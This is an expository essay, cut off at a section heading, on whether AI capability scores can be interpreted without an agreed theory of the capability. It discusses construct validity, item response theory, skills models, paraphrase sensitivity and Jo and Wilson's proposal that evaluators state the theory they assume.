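# Whether a Capability Can Be Evaluated Without an Agreed Theory of It

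## What does a capability score claim, and where does theory enter?

People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model, buyers to choose between products, and regulators to judge whether a system is fit to deploy. They want to know whether the system can reason, write software or give safe advice, and hardly any of them care about the questions themselves. Nobody can observe these properties directly, and researchers disagree about what some of them are. Psychologists have faced the same difficulty in testing human intelligence, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

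### From 310 right answers to "good at mathematics"

In a hypothetical case, a language model (a program trained to produce text) takes a 500-question mathematics test, and the evaluator reports a score of 62%. Concluding from the text the model produced that "this system is good at mathematics" requires several inferences.

The evaluator first has to score the model's answers. Each question on the test is an *item*. For each item, a script extracts the model's final answer, compares it with a key and records a match or a failure. If 310 of 500 items match, the score is 62%. Even this involves some judgement, since a model that reaches the right number but prints it in the wrong format gets no mark. The score records *performance*, which means a system's observed results on particular tasks.

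The next step is to generalize from these 500 items to others like them. If the items are a random sample from a larger pool, we can use ordinary statistics to estimate the model's success rate on the whole pool at 62%, give or take about 4 percentage points. With 50,000 items, the margin would shrink to less than half a point.

The step from that stock of items to mathematics is a different kind of inference, and adding more items doesn't make it safer. It infers a *capability* from performance, where a capability is what a system can do across a range of conditions rather than what it did on one test. A *construct* is an attribute that a test's designers intend it to measure and that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks in language processing, treats a capability as a construct that evaluators often cannot measure directly,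 so they have to gather indirect evidence.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes an imagined coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs and which passes every internal check. But the designers took the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site. Their scores are real and reproducible, but they reflect memory for particular solutions, so it would be false to conclude from them that "these models can code."

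*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named for. One form of evidence is expert judgment that the items cover the whole construct. Scores should also correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same construct than with scores on tests of different ones, and they should predict later outcomes that the construct ought to affect. The Stanford AIMS Lab uses a stricter definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. This position is a form of *measurement realism*. Because scores alone don't show what caused them, the lab's chapter relies in practice on accumulated evidence.

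The same steps are less tidy in a real benchmark such as GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, identify its construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task as giving short answers to the problems, and its scoring rule as an exact match with the key. GSM8K's designers noted that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning. They also gave their own model a calculator, because arithmetic errors, which have little to do with reasoning, could lower its score. Models did significantly worse on a similar set of questions that other researchers wrote later, probably because the original questions had appeared in their training data. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they ask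 for more clarity when readers take the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

### The two parts of a theory

Inferring a capability from test performance requires assumptions about how the test answers relate to the capability. Together these assumptions make up a *theory of the capability*, even if no one has written them down. This theory has two parts.

The *conceptual theory* is an account of what the capability is and what counts as having it. People can disagree, for example, about whether a system is good at mathematics if it gets right answers by any route, or only if it can also notice that a problem has no solution. They disagree even more about reasoning. At a workshop at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, participants walked to different areas of the room to show how far they agreed with deliberately controversial statements about AI. Stanford HAI's *Smart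 Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports that the exercise revealed almost no consensus on how to define AI "reasoning", or on whether AI systems have any such core property. Provocative statements tend to divide people, so this is weak evidence about how wide the split is, but it does suggest that specialists in evaluation are split too.

The *measurement model* is a statistical account of how the capability produces right and wrong answers. Two evaluators can agree entirely on what mathematical ability is and still choose different measurement models. One takes the plain average, which treats all 500 items as equally informative. The other uses item response theory, a family of models from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer depends on a hidden ability and on features of each item, such as its difficulty. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position*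 that under item response theory, two systems with the same percentage of correct answers can receive different ability estimates, depending on which items they got wrong.

These two evaluators are estimating different quantities. The assumed theory defines a score's *estimand*, the quantity that the score estimates. The evaluator who averages is estimating the expected share of correct answers over the stock of items, while the one who uses item response theory is estimating the value of the hidden ability. Conceptual theories also change the estimand, because they determine which items belong in the stock.

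The same is true of measurement outside AI. Philosophers of science call a measurement *theory-laden* when its value as evidence depends on theoretical claims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) holds that every use of observational evidence is theory-laden in this sense. In its example, a nurse who takes a patient's temperature with a mercury thermometer sees only the height of a column of metal. That height is evidence of a fever only if mercury expands regularly with heat and a thermometer used this way comes to match the temperature of the body, whether or not the nurse has ever thought about either claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* separates an instrument's *indications* (the height of the column, or the marks on a multiple-choice paper) from the *measurement outcome*, a claim about the thing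 measured, and notes that the same indications can support different outcomes under different models of the measuring process. Theory-ladenness does no harm where the assumptions are true, but the theory behind a test of reasoning is very much in dispute, while the theory behind a clinical thermometer no longer is.

### Disagreements about words, facts and purposes

Some disputes over a theory are about words. Investigators who thought of heat as a substance called caloric and investigators who think of it as the energy of moving particles could both write "temperature" and understand it differently. Participants in the Stanford workshop discussed a similar problem, the *jingle fallacy*, which is the mistake of equating two unrelated things because they share a label. If one laboratory uses "reasoning" to mean reaching correct answers to multi-step problems, and another uses it only for following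 a valid procedure, they may disagree about whether a model reasons even though they agree on everything it does. Defining the two meanings and giving them separate names would resolve the disagreement.

Renaming does not settle a dispute about facts. The eighteenth-century chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what caused the results of a test they both used on samples of gas. They ran the gas into a tube over water, added nitric oxide and noted how far the water level changed. They reported the same levels, but Priestley thought the change showed how much phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release) the gas contained. Lavoisier, once he had given up phlogiston, thought it showed free oxygen.

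AI evaluators can end up in the same position. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes a test with two pairs of items whose scores all rise and fall together. One theory explains this by two separate but related abilities. A rival theory explains it by a single general ability behind all the items, plus something specific to each pair. With suitable parameters, both theories imply the same correlations among the scores, so the answers alone cannot show whether a general ability exists, though other kinds of evidence might.

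People can also agree on the words and the facts but need the measurement for different purposes. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, use the example of mathematical ability. Software engineers might want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, and cognitive scientists how its mathematics resembles or differs from a human being's. A memorised shortcut that works in the application may satisfy the engineer, but it changes the whole result for the cognitive scientist. Branford and Kraft adopt a remedy from Hanna Wallach and colleagues. The evaluator starts from the *background concept*, the loose collection of things that different people mean by a term, and picks out a *systematised concept*, one explicit definition for a stated purpose. It makes sense to validate a test only after choosing that definition.

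Actual disputes are usually about both words and facts. The workshop participants differed over how to define reasoning, which is at least partly a matter of words, and over whether AI systems have such a property, which looks like a matter of fact.

How long evaluators should keep using several theories depends partly on how much of the disagreement is about facts and how much is about purposes. *Measurement pluralism* is the view that evaluators may legitimately measure a construct under several theories at once. *Provisional pluralism* allows this until one theory wins, which suits disputes about facts. For example, Priestley and Lavoisier could not both have been right about the gas now called oxygen. *Permanent pluralism* keeps several theories indefinitely, which suits an engineer and a cognitive scientist whose purposes may still differ however much anyone learns about the model.

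Jo and Wilson's pluralism about theories of capability can be read as permanent or provisional. They hold that no theory is strictly better than the others, because each has its own assumptions and trade-offs, which sounds permanent. They also expect theories to improve as understanding of AI models' behaviour improves, which sounds provisional. These views are consistent, since a set of theories can get better without shrinking to one. But provisional pluralists need to give some account of the evidence that would decide between the theories, while permanent pluralists need to explain why each theory belongs in the set. Without that explanation, a developer could add whatever definition flatters its own product.

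### How common contested definitions are

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened titles and abstracts and left 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 for the final review. For each article, one reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon tested, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories.

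The reviewers found a definition of the phenomenon in 78.2% of the articles. They classed 47.8% of these definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. They found evidence for construct validity in 53.4% of the articles, but the bar was not high, since authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users intend could count. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most authors did not take much care even in generalizing from their own test items to similar ones.

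Later accounts report the figure for definitions differently, partly because the paper's own recommendations apply the 47.8% to all benchmarks instead of only those with a definition. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), states that around half of the benchmarks target abstract ideas without clearly defining them. Branford and Kraft write that more than half rested on contested definitions or on none at all, which is correct as a combined figure: 47.8% of 78.2% is about 37% of all the benchmarks, and the 22% without a definition bring the total to about 59%. (The raw counts in the paper's appendix are 225 contested, 203 widely agreed and 27 without a definition, which gives 55%.) "Nearly half" fits only the contested share among benchmarks that have a definition. The press release's wording is the most misleading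 of these because it does not distinguish contested definitions from unclear ones, though a team can define "harmlessness" clearly in a way that many of its colleagues reject.

All these percentages are less reliable than they look. As a check, pairs of reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles. They agreed 53.7% of the time on whether an article defined its phenomenon at all, when chance alone would have produced 50%. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, that is 0.073. Agreement was 0.317 on whether the definition was contested and 0.305 on whether the authors assessed their benchmark's validity, against an average of 0.524 over all 30 questions. A different panel could well have produced noticeably different percentages. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and anything after 2024. It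 supports the rough conclusion that contested or missing definitions are common in published benchmarks better than it supports any exact percentage. The low agreement also supports that conclusion, because specialists reading the same article often disagreed about whether it contained a definition.

### Understanding, trusting and using a score

Evaluators will evidently keep reporting scores for capabilities whose theory is disputed, and it is not obvious that they are wrong to do so. Whether such a score can be understood, whether it can be trusted and whether it can be used are three questions that may have different answers.

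Understanding a score means knowing which quantity it estimates. Jo and Wilson's proposal that evaluators state the theory they assume is most relevant to understanding. Trusting a score means having good reason to believe that the estimate is roughly right and that the quantity is the capability of interest. Someone can understand what 62% means under a given theory and still have no confidence in that theory.

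How much a capability score needs to show depends on the decision it informs. A developer choosing between two drafts of a model may only need the scores to rank the drafts correctly. A regulator who clears a system because it scored low on a test for a dangerous skill needs the low score to mean that the system lacks the skill.

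## How can the same answers yield different capability scores?

Almost every AI evaluation produces a table with a row for each system, a column for each item and entries showing how each system did on each item. Stanford University's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix. Two evaluators can agree on every entry and still report different capability scores if they choose different measurement models. Jo and Wilson describe five such models that psychologists and education researchers first developed for testing people.

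### Averages

Classical test theory dates from the early twentieth century and has the simplest equation:

observed score = true score + error

The error has to average zero and be unrelated to the true score. If a person sat many equivalent versions of a test, good and bad luck would cancel out, and their average would settle at the true score. Truong and Koyejo (2025) note in *AI Measurement Science* that the true score is by definition this expected score over hypothetical repetitions. It is therefore specific to the test, not an ability behind it, and changes when an evaluator changes the test. The definition also guarantees that the errors average zero, so the evaluator is instead assuming that these are the right repetitions to average over.

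In practice, classical test theory means averaging a system's scores. The evaluator needs only one system's scored answers, and a higher average means a larger share of right answers on questions like those in the test. Jo and Wilson think nearly all current AI evaluations rest on this theory, including those that average something other than correctness, such as a measure of fairness.

Even a plain average can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a system's performance on the specific questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. When the agency's researchers compared language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the two estimates for each model were close, but the margins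 of error were wider for generalized accuracy because the test questions are only a sample of the wider set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Averages can also be equal for different reasons. NIST reports that a set of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models' results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question and varied more between questions. On the arguments, the models were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another.

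### Ability and difficulty

An evaluator who uses item response theory gives up the assumption that all items count equally. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = σ(aθ − b)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The system's ability is θ, and b is the item's difficulty. The remaining number, a, is the item's *discrimination*, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If b = 0 and a = 2, a system whose ability goes from 0 to 1 improves its chance from 50% to 88%. With a = 0.5 the same gain in ability only takes it to 62%. (Jo and Wilson use a(θ − b) in their appendix, which puts difficulty on the same scale as ability. The two forms agree when b is zero.)

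The evaluator assumes that, once we know a system's ability, knowing whether it succeeded on one item doesn't help us predict whether it will succeed on another. In the one-dimensional version, the evaluator also assumes that a single number, θ, is enough to describe that ability. A higher score then means a higher position on a hidden scale, though some psychometricians doubt that the scale corresponds to any real property of the test-taker. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Jo and Wilson set both by assuming that abilities among the AI models they tested follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so an ability of +1 is one standard deviation above the group's assumed mean.

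The logistic scale also stretches differences near the top. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that models with raw safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can lie nearly five standard units apart in estimated ability. This reflects a real difference in failure rates, since a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses in every thousand and 0.999 means one. Whether the gap is small or large depends on whether the reader cares about the difference in the share of safe responses, which is about four percentage points, or the ratio of unsafe ones, which is 43 to one.

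Item response theory needs much more data than averaging does. An evaluator needs answers from many different systems to estimate a and b for an item, which is one argument for publishing results item by item, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends. The number of systems is often small. In Stanford University's collection of benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam has answers from 19 systems to 1,792 items, and WebArena, a test of web navigation, has answers from 14 systems to 812 items. In agent benchmarks like WebArena, each "system" is a language model together with the software that directs its actions, so θ partly measures the software.

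In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, using item properties and capability distributions from six real benchmarks. The classical estimation methods could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could produce unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

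The theory is nevertheless widely used. With calibrated items, an evaluator can run an *adaptive test*, choosing each question based on the answers so far, and stop early. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical model to put around 40 benchmarks on a single scale. The index's designers describe the model as similar in spirit to item response theory.

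### Skills

A single ability score poorly describes a system that is excellent at algebra and hopeless at geometry. *Cognitive diagnostic models* replace θ with a list of skills, each of which the system has either mastered or not. The evaluator supplies a *Q-matrix*, a table of the skills each item requires. A system with the required skills answers an item correctly with probability 1 − s, where the slip rate s is the chance that it gets the item wrong anyway. A system without them answers correctly with probability g, the guess rate.

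The evaluator also has to decide what "having the required skills" means when an item lists several. Under the AND rule, known as DINA, the system needs all of them. Under the OR rule, known as DINO, any one is enough, which makes sense if there are several ways to reach the answer. Jo and Wilson give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. Suppose the slip probability s is 0.1, the guessing probability g is 0.2, and a system can add but not subtract. Its chance of a right answer is 20% under the AND rule and 90% under the OR rule. If it gets the item wrong, an evaluator using the AND rule would have expected this, while one using the OR rule would attribute it to a slip.

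A higher score here means the system is more likely to have mastered a particular named skill, and systems can't be ranked overall unless someone decides how much weight each skill gets. The evaluator needs answers from many systems, as in item response theory, and also needs the Q-matrix. *Curriculum Brain* (2026), a paper on diagnosing what students know, identifies building that table by hand as the real barrier to using these models at scale.

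*Bayesian network skill models* add connections between the skills. The evaluator draws a graph showing which skills depend on others (long division depends on subtraction, for example) and gives each dependence a probability. Answers to one item then change the estimated mastery of related skills that the item doesn't test. A higher score still means a higher probability of mastery, but that probability now depends partly on the graph, so the evaluator has to justify the graph as well as the Q-matrix.

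### Computation spent

Response-time models add a measurement that the others ignore, which is how long the test-taker took. In the standard version for people,

log T = τ − φζ + error

where T is the time spent on an item, τ is how long the item usually takes, ζ is the person's speed, and φ is how strongly speed affects that item. Time is informative about people because it reflects effort and fluency. For a language model it mostly reflects hardware, network delays and how the provider groups requests together.

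Jo and Wilson think that the idea is still useful for systems that can choose how long to reason. They let T stand for computation spent, such as the number of reasoning tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces while working towards an answer), and write

log T = τ + φζ + βZ + error

Here ζ is a system's tendency to deliberate, so its sign changes from minus to plus. The term βZ accounts for engineering conditions such as server load. With φ = 1, a system whose ζ is higher by 0.69 uses twice as much computation on the item. A higher ζ does not mean a more capable system, but it is useful alongside an accuracy or ability score, for example to identify a system that uses far more computation than an item needs. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) mentions recent work that adds response times and visible reasoning traces to item response theory.

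### Four items, two models

These measurement models can disagree on a test of only four items. In this example, all four items have difficulty b = 0, but two discriminate sharply (a = 2) and two weakly (a = 0.5). Language model A gets only the two sharply discriminating items right, and language model B gets only the other two right, so both average 50%.

Under the two-parameter model, the evaluator estimates a system's ability as the value that makes its observed answers most probable. At that value, the system's expected total equals the total it earned, with each right answer counting for its discrimination, a. Model A earned 2 + 2 = 4 out of a possible 5. The expected total at ability θ is 4σ(2θ) + σ(0.5θ), which reaches 4 at about θ = +0.86. Model B earned 1, which gives about θ = −0.86. Answers are weighted this way because a strong system should hardly ever miss a sharply discriminating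 item, while any system might miss a weakly discriminating one.

With four items, the difference is not statistically meaningful because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.93. Adding the normal distribution that Jo and Wilson assume for abilities would bring the two estimates closer together, to about ±0.5. Longer tests reduce the standard errors but don't remove the weights.

The Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model, gives every item the same discrimination, so all the weights are equal. Both models being tested have a total of 2, so they get the same ability (here zero). Under the Rasch model, two systems that answer the same items and get the same number right always get the same ability, even if the items differ in difficulty. Truong and Koyejo explain the Rasch model's special status among measurement specialists partly by the *sufficiency* of the total score,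 which means that the number of right answers contains all the information about ability in the answers.

So model A's lead comes entirely from letting discrimination vary between items, and the evaluator estimates discrimination from the answers of other AI models. If a different group of models had taken the test, the items with low discrimination estimates might have had high ones, and model B might have scored higher than model A.

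Now suppose that the sharp items test one skill and the weak items another, that the slip and guess rates are both 0.1, and that the prior probability of mastering each skill is 0.5. If a model answers both items for a skill correctly, the probability that it has mastered the skill is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. If it answers both wrong, the probability is about 0.01. Models A and B therefore have opposite profiles, and neither ranks above the other.

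A skill network changes the result again. Suppose half of the systems with the first skill also have the second, but only 5% of those without the first do. Model B appears to have the second skill without the first. Because that combination is rare, lucky guessing becomes a more plausible explanation of its right answers, and its probability of having the second skill falls from 0.99 to 0.83.

| Measurement model | Model A | Model B | Which is first? |
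|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| Rasch | θ = 0 | θ = 0 | Tie |
| Two-parameter | θ = +0.86 | θ = −0.86 | A |
| Two separate skills | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.99 | Neither |
| Second skill depends on first | 0.98 and 0.01 | 0.09 and 0.83 | Neither |

### Jo and Wilson's experiment

Jo and Wilson tried four of the five measurement models (all except the one for response times) on real answers from seven small open language models: Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) and Gemma (1 and 4 billion). Four of the eight tasks came from LMEntry, a benchmark of elementary language tasks such as picking the word that rhymes with a given word. The other four came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks, and included judging causal statements and spotting sarcasm. Each task had between 146 and 500 questions, and each question had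 20 rewordings sampled from a larger set that people had checked by hand. Jo and Wilson call the study a proof of concept, which is a fair description given how small the language models are.

The rankings by average and by item response theory mostly agreed, but item response theory separated some models that the averages could not, and the adaptive test did so with fewer questions. The clearest example is a model labelled "Qwen-3.5B" in the results. This is almost certainly the 3-billion-parameter model, because the list of models has no 3.5-billion version, and the results cover the 7-billion model separately and label another "Qwen-1B". On a task about whether any of five words belongs to a category, the model came first by both methods, but item response theory put it much further ahead. Its accuracy on the sarcasm task was the same, but its estimated ability there was lower.

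Jo and Wilson explain both results by difficulty, since the model did well on harder questions and the category task has more of them. When all the models answer the same items, however, the ability estimate depends only on the weighted total of correct answers, so a hard item counts for more than an easy one only if it also discriminates more sharply. Difficulty has a separate effect here only because the adaptive test can give different questions to different models. In this experiment, a "harder" question is one that the seven models tended to get wrong. Seven is very few for estimating the properties of hundreds of items, and Jiang and colleagues found that estimates could be unreliable under conditions that included a small set of AI models.

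The two skills models, which in this experiment both treated skills as matters of degree instead of mastered or not, gave similar results for most skills, but the network's estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. The difference seems to come from which skills Jo and Wilson included in each model. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only a lower estimate of social reasoning can account for poor results on recommending similar films. In the network, they added a skill called world knowledge, which film recommendation and causal judgment both draw on. The AI models did badly on those two tasks and comparatively well on sarcasm, which also draws on social reasoning. Missing world knowledge can therefore account for the failures in the network, and the estimate of social reasoning can stay high.

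A simplified model, in which each skill is either present or absent and there are no slips or guesses, shows how large this effect can be. If film recommendation requires only social reasoning, one failure proves that the system lacks it. If the task requires both skills, and each was as likely to be present as absent, three equally likely combinations could explain the failure. Only one of them includes social reasoning, so its probability is one in three rather than zero. Success on the sarcasm task would raise that probability to one.

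This explanation is convincing up to a point, but the network differs from the other model in two ways besides world knowledge: it adds a retrieval skill and lets skills correlate. Running the network without world knowledge would have isolated the cause. The answers also don't show which of the two estimates of social reasoning is better. That depends on whether recommending films requires social reasoning, which is a question about the task.

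### Skills models on thousands of AI models

Larger studies give some idea of how much the choice of measurement model matters when data are plentiful. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied the AND rule to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 very hard mathematics problems. They built the Q-matrix with software rather than by hand, grouping problems with similar text into 28 skills and then revising the groups to fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. The software first put one problem, about two quadratic equations with a common root, under complex numbers, probably because a cube root of 1 appears in the solution. The revision moved it to solving equations and finding the range of functions.

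Liu and colleagues ranked the language models by average mastery and by plain accuracy, and the two rankings correlated at 0.96. They take this as support for their mastery estimates. It also means that plain accuracy would have served almost as well for someone who only wanted a ranking. The mastery estimates add profiles of how well models have mastered individual skills. DeepSeek models, for example, had an average mastery of 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 on vector operations.

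"Mastery" is an odd word for what the estimates describe, though, because models that supposedly had every skill a problem required still got it wrong about half the time. (The paper's notation leaves it unclear whether the average rate of these slips is 0.47 or 0.53.) With slips that common, either the problems are hard in ways that the 28 skills leave out, or mastery comes in degrees.

Evaluators could also fit an item response model with many abilities instead of one, without naming them in advance. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared one such method, IRTNet, with their own, which uses a fixed Q-matrix of 100 named skills, on data from 3,811 language models and 9,523 items. When they retrained IRTNet from a different random starting point, its abilities had about zero correlation with those from the previous run. Rotating one set of results to best match the other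 raised the correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.43. Repeated runs with the named skills correlated at 0.96.

The named skills are stable because the researchers fixed them beforehand, so their stability isn't evidence that they are real. Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 of the links between questions and skills and rejected about one in six. IRTNet was also somewhat better at predicting which questions a language model would get right. On questions new to both methods, it scored 75 and the other method scored 72, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. An evaluator who insists that every dimension have a readable name therefore loses a little predictive accuracy.

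### What rewording a question does to the score

All these measurement models treat a wrong answer as partly bad luck, and assume that the luck evens out. Jo and Wilson argue that this is reasonable for people but not for language models, whose success depends systematically on a question's wording. In their experiment, accuracy on the original wording of a task differed from average accuracy over the rewordings by as much as 15 percentage points. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated one Llama model's performance but overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model. On causal judgment, the original wordings put the smaller Qwen and Gemma models ahead of larger ones from the same families, and the rewordings reversed both orders. Some of these differences may come from the order of the answer options, which the researchers also shuffled.

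They also report that success on a single question typically varied by 10 to 50 points across its rewordings. This figure is harder to interpret because they seem to have asked each rewording only once. With single attempts, a system that ignored wording and guessed between two options would vary by 50 points on the same measure. The 15-point shifts don't have this problem, since each comes from thousands of answers.

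In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, the shifts were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendation and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. Rankings may also be more stable than scores. Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* found that paraphrasing left rankings mostly unchanged across 264,761 questions, with a rank agreement above 0.9, where 1 means identical order.

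To handle wording, Jo and Wilson add a term to each measurement model. For averages it becomes

score on one wording = ability on the question + shift due to the wording + random error

They then assume that the shifts average zero over all the ways people would naturally phrase the question. Some such assumption is needed to separate ability from wording, because adding 5 points to every shift and subtracting 5 from the ability predicts the same answers. The assumption largely serves to define a system's ability on a question as its average success over natural phrasings.

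A benchmark normally contains one phrasing of each question, and the same few people or the same software usually write all the questions in the same style. A style that helps a particular system on one question probably helps it on the next, so the shifts in score caused by phrasing probably don't cancel, even over a large number of questions. They would cancel if the phrasings were independent draws from everything people might say.

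Generating more rewordings solves only part of this. As the number grows, random error and the effects of individual phrasings average out, and the score approaches the system's ability plus the average shift caused by the process that produced the rewordings. Suppose that a system's ability on a question is 70% and that a paraphrasing program favours tidy, formal sentences that help it by 5 points on average. Twenty rewordings will give a score of roughly 75%, and adding more will bring it closer to 75%, not to 70%.

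Jo and Wilson also state that if the rewordings are closer to natural phrasing than the original wording was, the leftover bias must be strictly smaller. But closer phrasing only guarantees a lower upper limit on the bias, and the bias itself can still grow. Suppose people use three phrasings of a question equally often. One raises a system's success rate by 10 points, another lowers it by 10, and the third makes no difference, so the shifts average zero as required. A benchmark that uses only the neutral phrasing has no bias, even though two-thirds of its phrasings would have to change to match natural use. A paraphrasing program that uses the helpful phrasing half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time has a bias of 2.5 points, even though only a sixth of its output would have to change. The upper limit, which here is the 20-point range of the shifts times the share that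 would have to change, has fallen from 13.3 points to 3.3.

Rewording is still a sensible check because it exposes scores that depend on a single phrasing. To measure the remaining bias, an evaluator would need to know how people phrase the question. Jo and Wilson consider the full distribution of phrasings unknowable, though for a particular product, records of what its users type would give a fair approximation.

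## Does stating the assumed theory make a score interpretable?

Depending on the measurement model, the same four answers can put language model A ahead of model B, level with it, or in no order at all. A reader who sees only the final scores can't tell which comparison the evaluator made. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state the theory they assume, and the case for doing so runs roughly like this:

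1. Every capability score presupposes a theory of the capability.
2. A reader who knows the theory knows what the score claims.
3. A reader who rejects the theory can still accept a conditional statement: if we assume theory T, then system M has level x.
4. So readers don't need to agree on T in order to interpret the score.

A statement like the one in step 3 is a *theory-relative result*. Jo and Wilson explicitly argue for the first two steps. The other two are a reconstruction, but probably a fair one, because Jo and Wilson decline to name a correct theory and still expect readers to benefit from knowing which one an evaluator used.

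### Testing the steps

An evaluator who reports only that a system matched the key on 310 of 500 items presupposes nothing about capability. Anyone who reads the 62% as a measure of mathematical ability does rely on a theory, and that person may be the reader. *ECBD* reports that the designers of HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, explicitly leave users to decide how to interpret and use the results. Each user then supplies a theory, and two users can supply different ones without noticing. They can't recover the evaluator's theory from the results either. For example, when all systems answer the same items, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as a plain average, so users can't tell from the ranking which one the evaluator used. The first step is therefore true of capability claims but not of scores themselves, which if anything makes disclosing the theory more useful.

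The second step fails if "knowing the theory" means knowing only its name. Jo and Wilson say that their skills models follow the AND rule, which requires mastery of every skill an item lists, but they then treat each skill as a matter of degree. A system therefore no longer reaches a point where it counts as having mastered a skill, and a reader who knew only the rule's name would misread the estimates. Jo and Wilson disclose this change, which a reader needs to know as much as the name.

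The third step depends on what "if" means. In elementary logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Someone who thinks T is false should then accept "if T, then M has level x" for every value of x, and so learns nothing from it. The statement is useful if it means that T and the recorded answers together yield the estimate x. Anyone can check this by repeating the calculation, whatever they think of T. Lavoisier, who did not believe in phlogiston, could still have worked out how much of it Priestley would infer from a given water level.

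Sometimes, though, no level is consistent with both the theory and the answers. Suppose the theory is the AND rule with no slips and no lucky guesses, and a system gets 3 + 4 − 1 right but 9 − 5 wrong. Under this theory, the system must have mastered subtraction to get the first item right, but then it would have got the second right too. If the evaluator allows slips and guesses, the software will return an estimate even when the model fits the answers badly, so a stated theory should come with a measure of fit.

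Other people reject a theory because they think its central term doesn't apply. Someone who doubts that any AI system has a property worth calling reasoning can agree that the calculation gives θ = 0.86, but may still refuse to say, even conditionally, that the system has a reasoning ability of 0.86. The conditional statement gives them only a number they can reproduce, though its author meant to convey more.

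### Clear results that are no use

A result can pass all these tests and still be worthless. Suppose a developer defines safety as the share of requests that a system refuses. A one-line program that answers every request with "I can't help with that" would score 100% for safety. The result is clear, and nobody who accepts the definition for the sake of argument could dispute it. But it doesn't help a buyer who wants an assistant that refuses dangerous requests and helps with the rest.

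HELM's measure of racial bias is a less extreme case. It counts how often a system's output uses words associated with each of several groups (such as the surnames "gomez" and "martinez" for Hispanic people) and compares the counts with an equal split. *ECBD* found the groups and word lists well described, but little justification for choosing those groups or for treating an equal split as unbiased. A system that accurately summarised news from Mexico would presumably use Hispanic surnames far more than others and would score as biased. Readers can learn from the description how the score is calculated, but they need other evidence to know whether it measures bias or matters for their purpose.

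Stating the assumed theory doesn't make scores comparable. Jo and Wilson warn that scores from different theories represent different constructs, so if ten laboratories each state a different theory, readers can interpret each result but can't rank them. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes current AI evaluation as largely a collection of incommensurable practices and proposes a shared formal theory of measurement. This would include checking whether a relation such as "at least as capable as" has the structure that a numerical scale requires.

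A fully explicit definition can still fail that check. Suppose an evaluator counts one system as more capable than another if it is better at two or more of three skills. On algebra, geometry and statistics, system A scores 3, 1 and 2, system B scores 2, 3 and 1, and system C scores 1, 2 and 3. Then A is more capable than B, B is more capable than C, and C is more capable than A. A single score for each system therefore cannot represent capability defined this way.

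### Carnap's tolerance

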